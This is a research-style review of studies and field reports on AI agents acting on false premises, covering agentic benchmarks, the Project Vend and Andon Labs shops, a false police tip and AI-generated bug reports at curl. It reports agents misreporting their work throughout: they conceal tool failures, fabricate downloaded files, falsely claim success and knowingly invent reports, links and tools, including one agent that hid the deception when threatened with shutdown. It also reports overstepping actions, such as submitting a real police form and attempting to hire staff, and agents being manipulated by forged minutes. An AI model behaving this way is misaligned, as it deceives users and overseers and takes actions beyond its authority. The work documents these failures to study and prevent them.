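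In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a harder situation, in which the agent has no independent source to consult. They distinguished two ways a fabricated environment can do damage, by making an agent adopt a false belief or by making it waste effort on structures that lead nowhere.

To measure false beliefs, the researchers asked agents to judge claims using ten retrieved passages, some of them false. They counted the share of definite verdicts that were wrong, excluding cases where the agent declined to answer. Across five models from 2024, this share was 7.9% with no false passages, 40.2% with one, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five. False passages written in the neutral tone of a news agency misled agents 55% of the time, compared with 42% for formal, citation-heavy text and 37% for rumours.

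The second test used a network of 9,878 real papers, plus fake papers that cited one another in loops. GPT-4o opened at least one fake paper in 94.6% of runs. Opening a paper is hardly a mistake when the agent cannot know that it is fake. The harm came from continuing, because models that entered a loop typically spent 44% to 73% of their lookups on fake papers. An agent can also score well on a benchmark of false premises by doing very little. Llama 3 entered a loop only 5.6% of the time, but it used the tools properly in just 8 of 450 runs and entered a loop in 7 of those.

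Zhan and colleagues repeated both tests on newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With half the passages false, the average share of wrong verdicts fell from 58.4% to 42.5%. The average rate of entering a trap was 72.7%, the same as for the four older models other than Llama 3. The researchers conclude that the two weaknesses are independent, so resisting one does not predict resisting the other. The newer results support this only in part, because Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both adopted the fewest false beliefs and entered the fewest traps. Five models are too few to establish whether the weaknesses are related.

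### Invented and ignored tool results

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks that they could not complete as asked. In 40 tasks, the tool for reading a file was broken. In another 40, the tool worked but the file did not contain the answer. Other tasks placed a readable file with a similar name beside an unreadable one, or asked the agent to download a document without giving it a download tool. In the last group, the requested document did not exist. The researchers counted a response as honest if the agent reported the problem or labelled any guess or simulated file as such. GPT-5 judged the responses.

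| What went wrong | What the agent did | Average over 11 models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-reading tool broken | Answered without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| File lacked the answer | Answered without reporting the gap | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| Only a similar file was readable | Used it without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| No download tool | Passed off a fabricated file as the download | 22.3% | 5–42.5% |
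| Document did not exist | Passed off a fabricated file as the document | 45.0% | 0–70% |

The fabricated files included medical records and policy reports. In the most elaborate cases, the agent wrote a document, saved it under the requested name, opened it and analysed it as though it had come from the internet. GPT-5 had the lowest rate for nonexistent documents, at zero. It still often wrote such files, but stated in them that the content was synthetic. Guo and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's specific training against deception, but GPT-5 still concealed a broken reading tool in 62.5% of tasks.

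An ordinary formatting requirement made agents more likely to conceal failures. Many tasks demanded an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left no space to say "I could not open the file". When the researchers removed this requirement, the rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one DeepSeek model and from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2.

Agents also falsely claim success when nobody has broken anything. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 public runs of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a database shows whether, for example, a refund went through. Agents failed in 1,730 runs and claimed success in their last message in 616 of these, or 36% of the failures and 6.2% of all runs. The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was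 45% for airline tasks and 48% for retail tasks, but only 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani treats this contrast cautiously because telecom was the only domain that allowed such checks and it differed from the others in other ways too.

An agent can also receive a correct result and fail to use it. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. For each question, a simulated tool returned a value that differed from what a model would probably remember, such as an unfamiliar share price, so a model that answered with the remembered value had not relied on the tool. Another 250 questions needed no tool and tested whether models called one anyway.

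The best model, Grok-4.3, called the right tool and used its result faithfully in 86.3% of the 750 tasks, and the average was 75.0%. Most errors came from not calling the tool, which happened in 12% to 29% of tasks, depending on the model. All models except two Llama 3.1 models ignored the result in fewer than 6% of tasks. No model added invented details to a result more than 2.4% of the time. The two Llama models also called tools for most questions that did not need one.

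The low rate of added details leaves out some invented tool outputs. Soni excluded a small model, GLM-4-9b, from the main results because it made no valid tool calls. In several cases, the model still named a tool as the source of its answer and gave plausible values. ToolFailBench classifies this as skipping the tool, although no tool returned those values.

Finance was the hardest field. Under a strict automatic rule, the typical model ignored the tool's result in 12.2% of finance tasks and 0.7% of cybersecurity tasks. Soni suggests that models have stronger associations with prices and market values, which compete with the tool's output. If so, a purchasing agent would be especially prone to rely on a remembered price.

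An agent that believed every tool output would do well on ToolFailBench and badly on EnvTrustBench. Both scoring rules are reasonable, because ToolFailBench offers no better source than the tool, while EnvTrustBench always provides a way to check the tool's output. A general instruction to trust or distrust tools therefore cannot be right in both situations. The agent has to know which source is authoritative for each fact.

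### False belief or false report?

An agent that invents a result after a tool fails may or may not know that the result is made up. Guo and colleagues call this behaviour deception, but they apply the term whenever the final report describes more success than the trajectory contains, regardless of what the agent believes or intends.

Some of their evidence points to false reporting. In the logs, the agent's own program prints lines such as "Dose found: None" or "Extracted value: None", and the agent then gives a definite figure. When the researchers told agents not to guess and to report anything unusual, the rate of concealment fell from 64% to 25% for the DeepSeek model, from 83% to 50% for Kimi K2 and from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5. This also suggests false reporting, because an agent that believed it had read the file would have had nothing to report. But the instruction may also have made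 the agents read error messages more carefully, and so corrected some false beliefs.

Other cases look more like false belief. Advani found that before Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely claimed success, it typically reasoned about why the requested action should have worked and did not check whether it had. This reasoning contains no sign that the model had noticed the failure, though a model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of what it believes.

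One kind can also turn into the other, when a false report becomes false evidence for a sincere belief. Once an agent has saved a fabricated document under the requested name, opening it produces a genuine tool output. A second agent, or the same agent after its earlier steps have dropped out of the prompt, has no reason to doubt the file.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests both what agents say and what they do when they are falsely accused of errors in correct work. It gives separate scores for accepting the accusation, failing to recognise the evidence against it, and damaging the work. An agent may apologise but leave the work intact, or cite the evidence that it was right and then break something. A single score for admitting a false error would not show whether the agent damaged the work.

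The distinction matters most for safeguards that depend on the agent's cooperation. An instruction to be honest can reduce false reports, but it cannot correct a belief that the agent does not doubt. Checking the agent's claim against the environment works in both cases. For example, if no download tool returned the file, the agent did not download it.

### Errors that would have paid off

The definition of a hallucinated opportunity is broad, because almost any false premise would make an action succeed if it were true. It helps to ask whether the false belief offered the agent something that the real environment did not. It did not for the coding agent that tried to import "env" instead of "Env", since the correct name would have worked just as well. But when a robot's planner imagines a washing machine, the robot can complete the task as stated only if the machine exists.

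| Error | Gain if the belief were true | What happens instead |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt module name (Shan and colleagues) | None beyond using the correct name | An error message |
| Remembered price in place of the tool's (Soni) | None beyond using the tool's price | The user gets a wrong figure, with no error |
| Upload to a false new address (Sheng and colleagues) | The upload reaches a working address, as it would have at the old one | The report goes astray, with no error |
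| Fake citation (Zhan and colleagues) | A useful source | Wasted tool calls |
| Invented answer to a colleague (Zhang and colleagues) | The list the agent needs | The colleague is misinformed |
| Imaginary washing machine (Chakraborty and colleagues) | A task that is otherwise impossible | An unusable or unsafe plan |
| Fabricated download (Guo and colleagues) | A task that is otherwise impossible | False data that look genuine |

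Across these studies, agents seem to make things up more often when they can't finish the task any other way. MIRAGE-Bench's impossible goals produced far more hallucinations than its pop-ups, and HEAL's unrelated scenes produced more than its synonyms. Soni found that models rarely added details when a tool worked, while Guo and colleagues found that models often fabricated whole files when the real ones were made unavailable. These last two studies are only loosely comparable because they used different models and tasks. Impossible tasks also leave more room for error, because the only correct action is to stop. Still, the pattern suggests that checks should be strictest when an agent that was stuck suddenly finds a way forward.

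### Graders, fair traps and older models

Several of these studies use a language model as grader, and Advani's results show that such graders can perform poorly. He asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to separate false claims of success from true ones in customer-service transcripts. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a grader gives a randomly chosen false claim a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect grader scores 1. No grader exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification in its prompt. A simple statistical classifier, trained on the wording of earlier transcripts, reached 0.83 on new tasks. The graders tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. Stronger models may do better.

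A grader can also approve an answer that has no basis. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a case in which two leading models scored an agent's answer at 0.85 or more out of 1. The record of the agent's tool calls showed that it had never retrieved the document the answer depended on.

How much this matters depends on what the grader has to decide. Guo and colleagues mostly asked their grader whether the agent had mentioned a failure, which is easy to check in the text. In MIRAGE-Bench, the grader has to judge whether an action relied on a misreading of a web page, which is harder. EnvTrustBench avoids much of this difficulty by inspecting the files and decisions an agent leaves behind.

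Automatic scoring has its own errors. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audits 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks to find cases where the scoring program was wrong or the task was impossible. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) also looks for undeserved passes, and finds passing results with no traceable computation behind them.

A planted falsehood is a fair test only if the agent could have detected it before relying on it. *SSCBench* (2026) therefore examines when evidence against the falsehood reaches the agent, in 120 airline and retail cases. If the evidence arrives only after the agent has relied on the falsehood, the error shows that the agent lacked information, but not whether it would have ignored a warning.

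The tested models are also dated. MIRAGE-Bench and HEAL tested models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models have since replaced the newest in EnvTrustBench (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). In the study by Zhan and colleagues, the newer models adopted fewer false beliefs than the older ones but opened fake papers about as often. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs less often than its predecessors, which suggests that the older rates are too high for some current agents. But Anthropic used its own tests, so its figures cannot be compared with an FPCR or a count of failed tool calls.

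## Field reports: false bargains and invented facts in shops and offices

For about a month in 2025, Anthropic let an agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The customers were Anthropic employees, who soon began trying to trick the agent, although nobody had designed the shop as a test of false premises. The agent sold real goods, so its errors cost money. It made up a payment account, priced goods below cost and passed up an excellent offer.

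### The first month of the shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment in which an AI agent ran a shop. Anthropic conducted it with Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates the safety of AI systems. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and had instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace chat program. Andon Labs' employees restocked the fridge and, without telling the agent, posed as its wholesaler. The shop's full history would not have fitted in the prompt, so the agent kept notes on matters such as its balance.

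Customers could pay through Venmo, a payment service. For a time, Claudius told them to send their money to an account it had made up.

Its most expensive mistake was selling metal cubes at a loss. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others wanted one too, Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. It then bought a lot of them to sell for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Quotes like these can lose money even if they are high enough on average. Suppose one cube costs 60 dollars and another 100, and the agent prices both at 85. Customers who look up the usual prices will order only the second, and the shop will lose 15 dollars on every sale. This resembles the optimizer's curse, except that the customers do the choosing, and they choose the items the seller has underpriced.

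Claudius also made the opposite error. A customer offered 100 dollars for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs 15 dollars online in the US. The agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. Even a 10% chance of an 85-dollar profit would have justified spending up to 8.50 dollars to find out whether the customer was serious, by the earlier formula for the value of a check. A safeguard that only inspects proposed actions cannot catch this kind of error, because the agent proposed nothing.

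On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation with Sarah at Andon Labs about restocking, but nobody of that name worked there. After a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded an invented meeting with that team, in which somebody had supposedly told it that its belief in being human was an April Fool's joke. The agent repeated this explanation to employees and went back to normal work. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode. The invented meeting happened to end it, but an invented supplier agreement could get into an agent's notes in the same way and affect its later orders.

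### Fifty dollars of credit for one dollar

Andon Labs later installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report* (August 2025) covers more than 500 users, six language models and over 14,000 dollars in sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly intervened.

An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 held a "Happy Hour" in which it sold everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. A customer who wanted nothing in stock asked to buy credit for later, and the agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. A second customer asked for a thousand of the same deal. The agent first treated this as a request for $1,000 of credit for $1,000. When he told it to recalculate, it agreed to give him $50,000 of credit for $1,000, calling this an "incredible business investment". It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit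 he was buying. Andon Labs puts the loss at $49,000.

The agent had both figures right, but it counted the 1,000 dollars as new capital and ignored the 50,000 dollars' worth of goods that it now owed. Looking up the facts would therefore not have helped, but a simple rule that compared credit issued with cash received would have. The agent could also recognise the problem when somebody raised it. After being asked whether Happy Hour was financially viable, it told Andon Labs that the goods would cost about 493,345 dollars against 40 dollars of revenue, although the same message still listed the sale of credit as a "major cash injection". It eventually cancelled the orders, so the loss was largely on paper.

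Human approval stopped some other bad deals. Slack originally showed the agents only people's names, so pranksters copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out because a person had to complete every purchase. In another case, a customer who pretended to have a $1 million budget prompted an agent to write an email asking the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license algorithms to the agent's vending business, but a reviewer blocked it.

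The agents also invented facts when nobody was offering them a bargain. One that used GPT-5 falsely told an employee that it had a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts. When asked for details, it made up a name and a list of inputs for the tool. When the employee threatened to shut it down, it promised to stop using the tool but never admitted that the tool didn't exist. Andon Labs thinks that most of its agents' false statements are unintentional, but that this one looks more like deliberate deception.

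In another case, the agent's reasoning gives stronger evidence that it knew its claim was false. An employee asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, for the latest safety inspection report, which did not exist. The model wrote in its reasoning that "we don't have the file" and that it could not send email. It then gave the employee a made-up link, reported that the inspection had found no fire hazards, and said it had emailed a copy.

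### What changed in phase two

The second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a more successful business. Claudius ran first on Claude Sonnet 4 and later on Sonnet 4.5. It had an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item, and a web browser for checking prices and delivery times. It could create payment links to collect a customer's money before ordering. It still could not pay suppliers itself, so a person had to approve each purchase.

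The agent's instructions also required it to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. In phase one, it had tended to quote a low price and an optimistic date immediately. The new procedure led to higher prices and longer waits, but Anthropic counts it among the most effective changes. Money-losing weeks became rare as phase two went on.

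These results support checking before quoting, but they do not isolate its effect because Anthropic also changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period. Employees also grew tired of pressing for discounts, which would have helped profits even if the agent had not improved.

Anthropic had less success with a second agent, a "CEO" named Seymour Cash that was supposed to supervise Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable despite the CEO, which shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both used the same model.

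The two agents approved one bad deal together. An engineer asked to fix a price now for a large quantity of onions in January. The CEO proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents each, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price had moved. The agents were ready to go ahead when another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans this kind of contract. In another case, an employee reported thefts from the fridge, and Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard at 10 dollars an hour. It had no authority to employ anyone, and the pay was below California's minimum wage. Claudius also accepted, without evidence, one employee's claim that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the CEO. It then announced that an employee named Mihir was the new chief executive, and the project's supervisors had to reverse this.

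The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) recounts a three-week trial of the agent Claudius in the newspaper's newsroom. In the first week, a journalist cited a fake company rule and told Claudius to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. Claudius also told another employee that it had left cash for her beside the machine, though it had no means of doing so. A colleague found her searching for the money. By about then, the shop was more than 1,000 dollars in the red.

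The newer version, which had Seymour Cash as its CEO, resisted for a while. Then a reporter posted forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the CEO's powers. Claudius warned the CEO that the minutes looked fabricated, and the CEO sensibly demanded that one of four named colleagues confirm the meeting. But after discussing the minutes with Claudius, the CEO accepted them, and everything became free again. Apparently nothing in the software made the decision wait for a confirmation. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the growing conversation history had made it harder for the agents to keep track of their goals and rules.

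For most of these false beliefs, somebody could have made a cheap check before the agent acted:

| What the agent treated as true | Cheapest check | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|
| This is the shop's Venmo account | Compare it with the account on file | The shop, or any customer who paid into it |
| The quoted price covers the cost of a metal cube | Look up the supplier's price | The shop |
| Selling 50 dollars of credit for 1 dollar raises capital | Subtract the credit owed from the cash received | The shop, on paper |
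| The person asking for cheap MacBooks works for Andon Labs | Look up the account's ID as well as its name | Nobody, because a person had to place the order |
| The onion contract is legal | Search for laws on onion contracts | Nobody, because an employee intervened |
| The board has suspended the CEO | Ask one of the supposed board members | The shop, which gave away its goods |

### A ship's cargo

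A chatbot can also pass false beliefs about an opportunity to people who then act on them. The CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials called off the operation, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026).

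No AI agent acted in this case. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the answer as a standard intelligence report. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated the report as accurate.

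The false premise was that the ship carried nuclear components. Officials eventually discovered the error by comparing that claim with the intelligence the chatbot had used. This was the easiest check, and the analyst could have done it first with some reading, without involving aircraft. The report's standard format gave no sign that a chatbot had identified the cargo. A note saying so might have led somebody to check sooner.

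The US military spent resources on the abandoned operation, and the ship's crew faced the danger of an armed boarding. One of CNN's sources believed the episode "almost started a war". The whole story comes from four anonymous people, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. It is also unclear from the public details whether the chatbot made up the cargo or misread a real item in the intelligence.

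### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic agent sent Philadelphia's police a tip about an unsolved murder through a public website. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic lists this among several kinds of unintended action and judges that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It does not name the organisations involved, but the police identified themselves.

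Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, which said "I recall seeing someone matching the description" and named a street mentioned on the page, but the page contained no description of the killer.

The evidence suggests that the agent did not believe the tip. Its instructions asked it to invent a task, it needed a plausible message to complete the form, and there was no description for it to misread. This evidence is indirect, and Claudius showed that a model can start to treat an invented role as real. But if the tip was only sample text, it was not a hallucinated opportunity in the strict sense. The agent's mistake would then have been its choice of action, using a working police form for an exercise.

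The tip's false premise was that its sender had seen a possible suspect. A program could have searched the trajectory for a source for this claim and found none. It would have been even easier to require a person to approve every form, which would have stopped the tip even if the model treated the claim as true. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms.

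A spam filter caught the message before any investigator saw it, so it did little direct harm. Had the filter missed it, detectives would have wasted time on the tip, and the victim's family might have been given false hope of news. bdnews24's *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the agent sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay unacceptable. The same article, citing the BBC, adds that an Anthropic agent filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, which processed none of them. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

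### Seventy-two eggs

In November 2026, an investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs that he had not meant to order, according to *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026). Smith had given a shopping agent a photo of his grocery list, and the agent put four cartons of 18 eggs in his online cart. When he asked why, it suggested that it had misread the line for eggs. Smith replied that his list had no such line, and the agent then said that it had added the eggs "without any reason".

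The false premise was that Smith wanted the eggs, and he bore the cost himself. Comparing the cart with the list, item by item, would have exposed the error with very little effort. A program could do this if it first turned the photo into text, preferably without relying on the agent's reading, so that it did not repeat the agent's error.

Smith also had a chance to prevent the mistake. According to the agent's message, it filled the cart and Smith checked it out, so he approved the purchase without noticing the eggs. In the MacBook case, the person completing the purchase had a far more obvious error to catch. An approval step would probably work better if the software highlighted the items that did not match the list.

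The agent's explanations are weak evidence about the cause. It offered one that fitted the situation, then dropped it as soon as Smith contradicted it. A record of how it had read the photo would be more useful than explanations it gave afterwards. The only source for the story is a screenshot that Smith posted online.

### Rates, causes and unnoticed cases

A striking case shows that an error can happen, but estimating how often it happens requires counting all the occasions when it could have. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. The sessions came from a public dataset and Transluce's own work, so the figure may not hold for other coding agents, let alone for agents in shops.

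Nobody has published a comparable count of the shops' decisions. A rate based on such a count would also reflect unusual customers. Andon Labs reports that on most days people tried several times to fool the agents at each site. An ordinary shop would probably face fewer forged board minutes, though its customers might try harder when real money was at stake.

Reports also over-represent errors that somebody noticed and thought worth describing. An agent that regularly pays 5% too much for paper will probably go unreported. Automatic monitoring only partly solves this problem. Andon Labs used other language models to watch its agents, but to save money, each model received only a short stretch of messages and often could not tell whether a claim was true. The company therefore also had a model search the longer records afterwards. Missed opportunities are even harder to find, because a sale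 that never happened leaves no order to examine.

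## Field reports: security flaws that do not exist

Software projects have better figures on false opportunities than the shops do, because maintainers, the people who look after a program, have to decide whether each reported security flaw is real. Many of them are volunteers. In 2025, maintainers of the program curl received so many AI-written reports of nonexistent flaws that they later stopped paying for any reports. By late 2026, most of the reports they received described real faults, but few of those faults put anyone at risk.

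### Why searching for flaws produces false alarms

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (small named pieces of code), and 10 of them contain a security flaw. A human or AI reviewer catches 90% of the flawed functions and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. The reviewer finds 9 real flaws and raises about 200 false alarms, so only 4.3% of the alarms are real.

The odds that a flagged function is flawed equal the odds before the review multiplied by the ratio of the reviewer's recall to its false-positive rate. With 10 flawed functions and 9,990 sound ones, the odds are 10/9,990 × 0.9/0.02, or about 9 to 200. Better recall would hardly help, since even if the reviewer caught all 10 flaws, only 4.8% of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, it could flag only about one in 1,100 sound functions. Alarms also become less reliable as flaws are fixed. Once the maintainers have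 fixed the nine flaws found, a similar reviewer can find at most one more, among about 200 more false alarms. An agent that reports only its most alarming suspicion is also subject to the optimizer's curse.

Rewards encourage people to submit doubtful reports. Daniel Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) describes the bug bounty at curl, the free tool he founded for transferring data over the internet. From 2019 to mid-2025, the project paid outsiders more than 90,000 dollars for reporting 81 genuine flaws, or about 1,100 dollars each. About 5% of the reports it received in the first half of 2025 were genuine. At that rate, a report earned its sender about 55 dollars on average. A report from somebody who had only asked a chatbot would have earned less on average, but it took almost no effort to write.

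The sender also lost very little if the report was wrong. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowers the reputation of people who send invalid ones, but they can open a new account. Three or four members of curl's security team spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Since one report in twenty described a genuine flaw, the team spent at least 30 hours for each flaw it confirmed.

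### From invented crashes to real bugs at curl

Stenberg estimated in July 2025 that about 20% of the year's reports were "AI slop", a common term for worthless AI-generated text. Many claimed a buffer overflow, a fault in which a program writes more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. His slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), analyze one example. The function said to contain the flaw did not exist. The reported crash never happened, and the report included a made-up session from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing when it crashes.

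The debugger session was invented tool output. We can't tell from such a report whether the model treated the flaw as real, but many of the senders apparently did. Stenberg thought that a lot of them believed they were helping. In those cases, a person acted on an opportunity that a chatbot had hallucinated.

According to LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, the project first asked senders to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans failed because people could return under new names, and public shaming helped only somewhat. The project finally ended the bounty at the end of January 2026 and left HackerOne.

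When curl returned to HackerOne in March, the reports had changed. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reports that 15% to 16% of them were confirmed vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than in 2024, before AI-written reports became common. The project was also getting reports about twice as often as in 2025. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that made-up reports had practically disappeared by October, although all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent.

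Ending the bounty may have discouraged some careless reports, but better models probably explain more of the improvement. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites the CyberGym test, in which models found under 20% of known flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Bounties may still attract bad reports, however. ITPro reports that Google paused its bounty for open-source software because of automated submissions, most of them invalid.

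AI had helped curl even during the worst period. *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a blog post on the decision, notes that Stenberg already knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. By May 2026, AI code analysers had prompted 200 to 300 fixes in less than a year, including probably a dozen or more for confirmed vulnerabilities. That autumn, Anthropic found a flaw that the curl team rated high severity, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 14 November 2026. In May, he had written that the last published high-severity flaw dated from October 2023.

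Valid reports also take time, often more than false ones. The team has to understand the fault, judge its importance, write a fix, find out when the fault first appeared and explain it to the public. Stenberg wrote in an email of 24 October 2026 that about ten new reports had arrived on each of several days. The team then decided to handle all but the most serious reports in public, so that outsiders could help.

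### How many findings survive review

Some of the largest counts come from Anthropic, whose coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026) tracks flaws that Claude models found in open-source software. Six outside security firms review some of them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an earlier update on the same effort, covers findings that the model had rated high or critical in severity. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports a smaller check in which professional security testers examined 97 findings from an early version of OSS Scanner. This service sends AI findings to maintainers without human review.

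The curl team itself has judged three sets of findings. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) covers a scan with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected partners. Stenberg's email of 12 June 2026 mentions an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, presumably with OpenAI's models. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) describes 45 supposed vulnerabilities that arrived in one batch in November.

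| Findings | Who judged them | Number judged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's scan of curl, May 2026 | curl's team | 5 | 1 (20%) |
| Trail of Bits' audit of curl, June 2026 | curl's team | 22 | 1 (5%) within about a week |
| OSS Scanner's scan of curl, November 2026 | curl's team | 45 | 5 (11%) |
| High and critical findings in many projects, to May 2026 | Mostly security firms working with Anthropic | 1,752 | 1,587 (91%) |
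| High and critical findings from an early OSS Scanner | Professional testers | 97 | 85 (88%), plus 11 duplicates |
| Findings of all severities, to November 2026 | Security firms working with Anthropic | 6,376 | 6,009 (94%) |

The gap between 11% and 94% comes largely from what each group counts as confirmed. Of OSS Scanner's 45 findings in curl, the team accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, meaning real faults with no significant effect on security. Three were not faults at all, and one was completely wrong. So 41 of the 45 findings, or 91%, pointed to something that needed fixing, which is close to Anthropic's figure. The security firms also count faults that a maintainer will probably never fix, such as those in code that users rarely reach.

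Other differences also matter. Many people and tools had already searched curl for flaws, so it probably had fewer left to find than most programs. The team had also recently raised its standard for minor vulnerabilities. People are not much better than AI at telling real flaws from false ones. Before AI-written reports became common, the share of reports to curl that were confirmed as vulnerabilities was no higher than in spring 2026.

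The 94% applies only to the candidates the firms had reviewed. They started with the most severe and had covered about a sixth of Anthropic's 37,966 candidates, a total that includes every distinct crash or suspicion Claude produced. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 findings straight to maintainers and warns that these may include false positives.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, questioned Anthropic's figures after comparing them with the company's public ledger of findings. In September, the ledger listed 202 fixed findings and 245 withdrawn ones. The number of withdrawals is a reason for caution, but a withdrawal does not always mean that the flaw was imaginary, because Anthropic also withdraws duplicates of known issues and entries that it has replaced after an edit (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

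Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is harder to explain away. Claude put 91.5% of the findings that both it and the maintainers had rated in the top two categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. The security firms also lowered many ratings. They confirmed 62.4% of Mythos Preview's 1,752 high or critical findings at that level. Mistaking a minor fault for a serious one is also a hallucinated opportunity, since it makes the find seem more valuable than it is.

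Claude has also overstated its successes to attackers using it. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) reports that the model frequently exaggerated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries.

### Checking a flaw by reproducing it

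A reported flaw depends on several premises, and the easiest to check come first. The named function must exist in the current version of the program, which a text search can confirm or rule out in seconds. That search alone would have exposed the fake report in Stenberg's slides.

Next, a tester builds the program in an environment cut off from real systems, because agents have intruded into other people's systems during security evaluations. The tester then runs the reproducer, a small program or input file that should trigger the fault. For a memory fault, the tester runs the program under a separate tool that stops it and records an error whenever it uses memory it should not, so the verdict depends on the tool's record rather than the model's description. As a control, the tester can run the same input on a version with the proposed fix. If the error remains, the model has misidentified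 the cause or the fix does not work.

A check is less reliable when the model that reported the flaw also carries it out. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, the internet company Cloudflare saw Mythos Preview write a test for its own finding and run it in a scratch environment. This is much better than no test, but a model that has misunderstood the program can write a test based on the same misunderstanding. Rereading the code is a weaker check than running a test. In the May scan of curl, the AI rechecked every candidate against the source code before recording it and labelled five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but the curl team rejected four of them.

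The last step is to remove duplicates, which are real faults that the maintainers already know about. Duplicates made up 11 of the 97 findings from the early version of OSS Scanner. They are common because many people run similar tools on the same code, and waiting to report a flaw makes them more likely. Garrity found that someone had fixed 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger before Anthropic reported them. In November 2026, Anthropic lowered three of its published totals after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated one another.

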